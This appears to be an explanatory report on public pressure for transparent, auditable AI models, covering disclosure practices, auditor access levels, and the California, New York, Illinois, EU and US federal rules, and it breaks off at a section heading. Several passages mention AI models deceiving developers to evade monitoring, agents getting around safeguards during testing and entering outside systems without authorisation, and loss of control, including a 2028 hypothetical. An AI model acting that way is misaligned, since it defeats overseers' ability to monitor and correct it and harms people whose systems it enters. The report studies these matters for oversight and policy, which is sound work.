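# Public pressure and the move toward transparent, auditable AI models: drivers and likely outcomes

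## What it means for an AI model to be transparent or auditable

Transparency usually means that the company behind an AI model discloses how it built, tested and uses the model. Auditability means that an outsider can check this information. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a standard fixed in advance, and auditability as the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make such an evaluation possible. Since 2023 the public, company staff, watchdog groups, courts and lawmakers have pressed developers (the companies that train AI models) for both, but they do not all want the same information. A publisher suing over copied articles needs to know what the training data contained, while a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs test results and incident reports and has little need for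 details of the training data.

### From training data to product

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and the weights determine what the model does. The arrangement of units and connections is called the architecture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a system into six stages, and there is information a developer could disclose at each one.

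Developers begin by collecting and cleaning training data, much of it from the internet. They could publish the sources, the licences, the mix of languages and subjects, and what they filtered out. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights to reduce its mistakes. Developers could disclose the architecture, the hardware, the energy used and the amount of computing power, or "compute". In post-training, people or automatic checks reward some outputs and penalise others until the model behaves roughly as the developer wants. For this stage, developers could publish a behaviour specification, or model spec, which sets out how the model should respond.

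The developer then builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. It also includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before whatever the user types. Large developers also test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results in a system card (or model card), a report released with the model.

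Developers release models in two main ways. Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. Many recent models of both kinds generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. The developer of a closed model can show, summarise or hide this trace. After release, the developer builds up records of who uses the model, what they use it for, and what went wrong. Developers may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report* found that the public and policymakers know particularly little about this internal use.

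*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which scores developers annually on 100 items of this sort, found that companies disclose least about the data and compute used to build their models, and about how the models are used and the economic effects of that use. Companies disclose more about test results, though often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

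### Documents about a model and the model itself

Most of what developers publish in the name of transparency is documentation, such as system cards, summaries of training data and safety frameworks (a developer's plans for assessing and limiting severe risks). A developer can publish these documents without giving anyone access to the model's internals. The internals include the weights, the architecture, the activity inside the network as it runs, and the data and code used in training.

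*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes between documentation of training data and access to the data itself. Documentation covers details such as the dataset's size, its sources, and whether it contains personal information. Access can range from a yes-or-no answer on whether a given book is in the dataset to the full dataset. The difference matters because outsiders can rarely check the documentation by querying the model. A model can memorise a passage without reproducing it on request, and querying it cannot establish whether the people in the data gave their consent.

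A developer can also do the reverse and release a model's internals with little documentation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download the weights of its V4-Flash model. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pre-training, and V4-Flash met three. Of the 27 open-weight entries in their sample, 23 met the criterion for the size of the training data, but only five met the one for how the developer acquired it. None met the criteria for the mix of subject areas or access to the training code. The criteria are strict, so documentation that fails one may still contain some useful information. But Islam and Zaman mostly left out models without a technical report, which probably makes the field look more transparent than it is. Another 14 entries were fully open, meaning that the developers had released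 the training code and described the data well enough for others to reproduce it.

Someone who downloads V4-Flash has the whole model but still cannot tell what data it was trained on. Having the weights is also not enough to understand how the model works. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) noted that most people cannot read source code, and that even experts may fail to predict a program's behaviour from it. Weights are harder still to understand because they are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and researchers understand the inner workings of models poorly, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Some researchers use "transparency" to mean an explanation of why a model gave a particular output. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) noted this usage but examined what developers share about their practices instead.

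### Three audiences

People use "transparency" for both public disclosure, which anyone can read, and restricted disclosure, which goes to a government or another party the developer has chosen, such as an auditor or a business customer. This causes a lot of confusion.

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models has a chapter on transparency, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page. Developers who sign the code agree to give documentation to companies that build on their models. They also agree to give it to the EU's AI Office, which oversees such models, but only on request, and officials must keep it confidential. A *Model Documentation Form* shows which of these recipients each item is for. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing the information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,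 2026) reserves the word "transparency" for information that is fully public, which would exclude most of this disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot by itself create public trust. That seems a fair description of the EU code.

A model can be auditable even if its weights and training data stay secret. A financial auditor reads ledgers and contracts that shareholders never see, then publishes an opinion on whether the accounts are sound. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Auditors would check a model's system card against confidential evidence, as they check a financial statement against company records. The public would see only the auditors' conclusions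 and would have to trust them.

### What an outsider can reach

Specialists describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, in order of increasing depth, and Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" for the documents and other material around a model. Papers define these labels differently, so it is safer to ask what an outsider can actually access. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning traces as grey-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists them under black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box refers to the logs, prompts and tool records of a business that runs another company's model.

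An outsider with only query access can send inputs to a model and study its outputs. One working example is enough to show that the model can do something dangerous, but failing to find one doesn't show that it can't, since nobody can try every input and a cleverer prompt might have succeeded. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum any auditor should have, and frames an audit as a hypothesis test of whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a stated claim about the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* points out that a regulator who arrives after an accident typically starts with only query access and depends on the developer's cooperation for anything more.

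Reasoning traces and partial access to a model's internals help to explain test results. Suppose a model gives no useful answer to a question about growing a pathogen. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have learned in training to refuse, and the trace can help an evaluator (an outside body that tests models) tell which. Evaluators may also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives them a steadier estimate of its abilities than collecting answers one at a time. If the developer lets them train the model further on their own data, they can bring out harmful abilities that the safeguards had masked and better judge the worst case.

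Full access to the weights and internal activity lets evaluators look for abilities or tendencies that no prompt has brought out. They can change the network's internal state directly and see how its behavior changes, or search for patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as honesty or lying. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate assessments but also the greatest risk of leaks, because an evaluator could use it to reconstruct parts of the model. They think developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers.

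None of this reveals much about the company. An auditor needs access to documents and people to find out whether staff followed the safety framework, or whether the developer left bad test results out of the system card. Brundage and colleagues list items an auditor might request, including incident reports, board minutes, decision logs, records of computing use, and interviews with staff and executives.

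Deep technical access to a model does not bring access to its developer's documents or staff. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights has deeper technical access to that model than any outside tester, including government institutes, had to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic as of January 2026. But some of those testers had seen confidential documents, and on one occasion had interviewed a member of staff, which downloading the weights does not make possible. Developers' own teams have the deepest technical access, but they also miss things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users and outside researchers come across behaviour that may never appear in controlled tests.

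Practice varies between developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, credits Anthropic with leading the industry by publishing both its system prompts and its behaviour specifications. The usual position in 2026 is roughly this, with the evaluators' access as Brundage and colleagues described it in January:

| Item | Anyone | Governments and chosen evaluators |
|---|---|---|
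| Training data | Often the size and a broad description | Evaluators rarely, if ever, see the data |
| Compute | Seldom the full amount | Evaluators rarely see the records |
| Weights and architecture | Open-weight models only | Rarely more than the public |
| System prompt and intended behaviour | From some developers | Depends on the agreement |
| Reasoning traces | In full for open-weight models; otherwise the developer decides | A few limited pilots |
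| Test results | Summaries in system cards | Sometimes more detail, or a private assurance |
| Incidents | Cases the developer chooses to publish | Reports, where a law requires them |
| Internal use | Very little | Very little |

### From disclosure to accountability

Most people who ask for disclosure want it as a way to hold developers accountable. For that to happen, the developer must release information, someone in a position to act must understand it and act on it, and the developer must bear a consequence, such as a fine, a lost contract or a forced change to its product. If any of these steps is missing, the others achieve little.

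Shen and colleagues describe three ways rules on training data fall short of this. A rule may not require the information needed to achieve its purpose. The information developers disclose may go unverified. And even accurate information may do little to change developers' practices or the public's understanding.

A novelist may suspect that a developer trained a model on her books. A summary stating that the data include copyrighted works is of little use to her, because she needs to know whether her own books were included. If the developer says they were not, she cannot confirm it unless somebody independent has searched the dataset. Even if the developer says they were, she needs a court that will hear her claim and a judgment expensive enough to matter to the company.

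The people who receive the information often cannot impose a penalty. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes transparency as internal control, which helps to identify who was responsible for a decision, from public transparency, which informs the governed, and links each to accountability in a different way. A newspaper reader may understand an AI developer's system card but have no power over the company. An auditor may discover a serious breach but have a contract that forbids publishing it. For that case, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

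## What the law requires developers to disclose

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring some of this disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's heaviest duties do not apply until 2028. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. The US federal government has only a voluntary testing scheme and has kept most of its details private.

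The California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) traces all three to one template, and *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) identifies only minor but meaningful differences between those two states' laws. *Toward a Federal Framework* (CSIS) describes an emerging consensus that developers should write, follow and publish a safety framework.

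### Who the state laws cover

All three laws use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish some basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the laws' civil penalties apply only to large developers.

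The laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover discrimination, privacy or copyright.

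Some summaries of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the act a threshold of 100 casualties and a condition that the model cost more than $100 million in compute. The amended text (New York State Senate) contains neither and uses California's figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

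### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers the ten topics listed in AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

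A developer must also follow its framework, which makes its own promises enforceable. But none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer could comply by choosing lax thresholds and sticking to them. It could also weaken its framework later, provided it published the new version and a justification on time.

The other main document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Most companies would put this on a product page anyway. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing all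 this meets the requirement. The laws do not say how detailed the summaries must be, so a developer need not include enough information for others to repeat its tests. Illinois requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

Lawyers have read the Illinois timetable differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets a 2028 start date only for the framework and the audit, so the reports seem to be due from January 2027. The difference matters little in practice because California already requires nearly the same report.

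Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They do not need an official's approval before redacting.

All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule extends beyond the required documents, so it presumably covers a blog post or an interview with the chief executive.

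### What only the state receives

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public cannot request these summaries, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws.

The exemption also covers reports of "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
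- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

This list is narrow. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first item until somebody was hurt. MLex (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems. Under these definitions, a developer would have to report such a break-in only if it caused injury or catastrophic damage, or involved the kind of deception described in the last item.

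California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. The public receives an annual summary in which the state has combined the incidents and removed the names.

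| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
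| First annual incident summary | 2027 | 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Statement of major owners | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's new office can also write further rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements, without another vote in the legislature.

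### Whistleblowers and penalties

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities or a responsible colleague about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. Neither law extends this protection to employees who go to a newspaper.

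Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused. In California, if an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly also amended the state's general whistleblower statute to protect employees outside the safety team who report a violation in good faith. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

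In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. A member of the public who thinks a system card is misleading can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under these laws.

### The Illinois audit

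Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them.

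From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. That section contains the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit covers them only indirectly. For example, the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents, and the developer must follow its framework. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally, which is broader than the text.

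The audit therefore mainly tests whether the developer did what it said it would do. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess the internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe or the framework is good, though the auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's policies for ensuring compliance.

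Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient. The Act does not require developers to change auditors after a certain number of years.

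Auditors must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer can insist that they read documents on its premises, take no copies, limit their notes and keep the contents confidential. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model or its weights. It is therefore unclear whether auditors may rerun a test to check a reported result. An auditor could argue that the check requires it, and a developer could answer that "materials" means documents.

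It is also unclear what standard the auditor should apply. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the standards for AI are still being developed. MLex reports that in September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. These laws create standards and infrastructure for audits, whereas the Illinois law requires developers to undergo them. BSA, a software industry group, objects that California is acting before the standards are ready.

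The developer receives the finished report and within 30 days must publish a short summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. These officials can request access to the report, but the Act permits the same redactions then, so the state cannot use this part of the Act to demand the unredacted report.

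The exemptions from the public-records law mention unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General, so the drafters evidently thought either might receive one. A developer could hand a report over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Still, the developer makes the redactions to its own audit report, and the officials who would enforce the law ordinarily see no more than the public does. This is weaker than what Brundage and colleagues proposed, in which a regulator would sometimes receive the full report.

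### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers far more models. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

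The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* compares this figure with the states' threshold of 10^26, ten times higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. In addition, it must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

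The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They also agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified after searching. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

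Developers have to make little of this public. Under the Code, they need to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The states require less analysis than the EU does, but they make developers publish more of it.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus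 on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026. Those duties concern uses such as screening job applicants and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

### Training data

The EU summary requirement and California's AB 2013 are the two main rules that make developers tell the public about training data. In the Commission's template for the EU summary, developers give the broad size of the data, the names of large public datasets, and a general description of licensed data, user data and data generated by other models. They must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they collected from each, though small companies can give a shorter list.

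AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and has no compute or revenue threshold. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters, it covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website, including their sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It specifies no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.

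A large newspaper might find its website on the list that the EU requires developers to publish, but a novelist could check for her books only by searching the public datasets that a developer names.

### The federal scheme

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers can ask the government whether their model qualifies. If it does, they give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a group of early users they choose together with the government. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which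 the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order gives the public no definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. The government finalised its framework for the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five days later, Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reported that a public-records request by the group Protect Democracy had produced 132 pages, which in his view revealed the framework only "very partly".

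Federal testers may also not be fully independent. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, were reporting informally to a White House office.

Congress has not replaced any of this with a binding rule. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits nationally and displace some state duties, had not advanced by September.

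### An example: one release in 2028

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue in 2027 releases a closed model in March 2028, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. That is three times the states' threshold and 30 times the EU's. The company offers the model in all three states and in the EU, and has signed the whole Code of Practice. If the current rules still apply, this is who receives what:

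| Recipient | By the time of release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework; system card with summaries of risk assessments; training-data summaries for California and the EU | Redacted Illinois audit report and a short summary; anonymised annual incident figures |
| The states | The public documents; statements of major owners (New York and Illinois) | Summaries of internal-use risk, usually quarterly; incident reports; the redacted audit report (Illinois) |
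| The EU's AI Office | Notice that the model has crossed the threshold; safety framework; model report | Technical documentation on request; serious incident reports |
| The Illinois auditor | Possibly nothing yet | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |

Businesses that build on the model in the EU would also receive documentation about its abilities and limits. The federal government would get early access if the company volunteered and the model scored high enough on the classified benchmark.

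The duty to hire an auditor begins in January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public might not read an auditor's findings on the March release until 2029.

Now suppose that in June 2028 staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to avoid monitoring during ordinary work, and that this materially increases catastrophic risk. The company has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. The public might read about the incident in the states' annual reports in January 2029, but without the company's name. If the company failed to report the incident, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.05% of its revenue. The maximum EU fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be about $60 million.

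Hardly any of the material in the table is model internals. Nobody listed automatically receives the weights, the training data, the training code or a record of the network's internal activity. The AI Office can ask for a description of the architecture and the training process. The Commission can demand access to the model itself, including source code, but only to investigate systemic risks or when the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The auditor might see some internals if they count as materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The state laws address weights mainly by requiring the developer to publish a description of how it keeps unreleased ones from being stolen or altered.

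## The case for telling the public

The state laws make developers publish documents about their models but let them keep the models private. The researchers whose work those laws build on think requiring these documents is the right first step, because nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write detailed safety rules. Many people who build open models think this approach leaves too much control with too few people, and want developers to release the weights, data and code.

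### Trust but verify

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three academics and policy experts for advice. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). They endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach they recommended.

Developers know more about their models' risks than any government does, because they run the tests and keep the logs. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. When a company can keep its findings to itself, the public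 may learn of a danger only through injuries and lawsuits. The tobacco companies eventually reached a settlement in 1998 that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The comparison is not meant to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

Good rules are also hard to write early. In mid-2025 some experts thought that AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of human control over AI were decades away, while others thought they could happen within months. Strict rules might have required useless precautions, but waiting for proof might have meant acting too late. Early choices also tend to last. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day, yet security gaps remained when the network opened to business. Because early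 choices tend to last, legislatures have reason to act early and to choose rules they can revise.

Disclosure rules suit this situation because they cost relatively little and produce evidence that legislators can use to make later rules more specific. Developers already write much of the material for their own use. If three years of incident reports showed many models evading monitoring and almost no thefts of weights, a legislature could require better monitoring and leave weight security alone. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this kind of loop for incident reporting, starting with a short list of reportable events, then reviewing the reports and revising the list.

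They would also revise compute thresholds. The amount of computing used in training is fairly easy to measure but predicts risk poorly, so they would use it at most as a first filter. The thresholds could rely more on tests of dangerous abilities, or on figures for how widely people use a model, once those measures are reliable.

A state could do all this with confidential reports, but Bommasani and colleagues want much of the material to be public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, and government agencies have limited resources. Publication also makes a company with poor safety practices stand out from its competitors, which gives every company a reason to improve. Both Bommasani and colleagues and Partnership on AI expect publication to build public trust.

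They do not want everything published, since details of a security flaw should go first to whoever can fix it, and trade secrets can go to the government alone. But they think these conflicts are less serious than they look, because developers publish so little now that releasing a good deal more would do almost no harm. For example, a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know.

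The "verify" half of the slogan means outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues consider these measures necessary because a company can mislead the public even when good evidence exists.

### The approach a year later

When SB 53 passed, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented it as a blueprint for rules that generate evidence. The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, followed in November 2026 with a longer assessment, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It reports that some of the risks were no longer hypothetical, as models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had entered outside databases without authorisation.

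The Carnegie researchers still favour the approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and later policy draws on what everyone has learned. But they say SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". They think California must build a stronger system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat several basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a safety framework should be.

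Other states have already built on the California law. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that are trying out different rules, and Illinois has added an audit. It is less clear that evidence from disclosure led to this change, since California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, after Illinois passed its law. This slowness is a problem for the whole argument, because developers release new models every few months, while a legislature may need years to collect evidence, agree on what it means and pass another law.

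The report's contributors also have close ties to the companies and the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the new one, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the new report, has moved to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at the California office that receives incident reports. All three finished their work on the report before changing jobs. Because the argument depends on the public placing some trust in the companies, readers may want to know where its proponents work, though their moves don't make the argument wrong.

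### Can the public use it?

One objection is that most people cannot do anything with what developers publish. A parent reading a system card cannot tell whether a test of biological knowledge was hard enough. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a version of this objection called "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of disclosure takes the place of real change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient".

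Bommasani and colleagues reply that the parent does not have to do this alone. If the system card is public, an academic can criticise the test, a journalist can report the criticism, and a regulator can ask the company about it. With a confidential report, only the official who received it can start that process. They add that governments should plan in advance how to analyse the information and what decisions will depend on it.

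The first part of the reply is convincing but limited, and much depends on the second. In November 2026 the Carnegie researchers still listed how to sort through incident reports as a decision California had to make. The tobacco case also supports disclosure less clearly than it first appears to. The US Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, after lobbying by the companies, regulators required only one line on each packet, warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The public had already been told the main fact, but the companies were still able to keep the warning weak. Their internal documents eventually mattered, but they came out through lawsuits.

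### Opening the whole model

People who want fully open models start from a distrust of small groups controlling AI. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open OLMo models, asked in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" Hrant Kostanyan, who works on governance at the open-weight model developer Reflection, argues in *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (Kostanyan, 2026) that whoever controls AI will also determine how its risks are defined and tested.

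The same worry applies to any restricted group of readers. A regulator may be short of staff or too close to the industry. An auditor may want to keep a client. Even an honest and well-funded expert can miss something. If anyone can examine the model, other people may catch what they missed.

Supporters of openness have other motives too. Lambert lists scientific progress, personal freedom and commercial interest alongside concern about the concentration of power. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) emphasises ownership, with examples such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models because there is no commercial market for them. Large companies also have money at stake. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories defended open weights in a July 2026 letter, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI, Google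 and Anthropic did not sign it.

The movement can depend on a few powerful people. Jensen Huang championed open models for years as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his departure could weaken them, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

As the DeepSeek example showed, weights alone are not enough for this. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns of "open-washing", in which a developer gains the reputation or legal benefits of openness without releasing what others need to study the model. *Instella* (2025), a technical report on a fully open model, gives the example of contamination. If a public test's questions were in the training data, the model may score well because it memorised the answers, and outsiders can hardly check this without the data.

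Developers of open-weight models disclose more on average than developers of closed ones, but few release everything needed for such checks. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### What outsiders can check in Apertus

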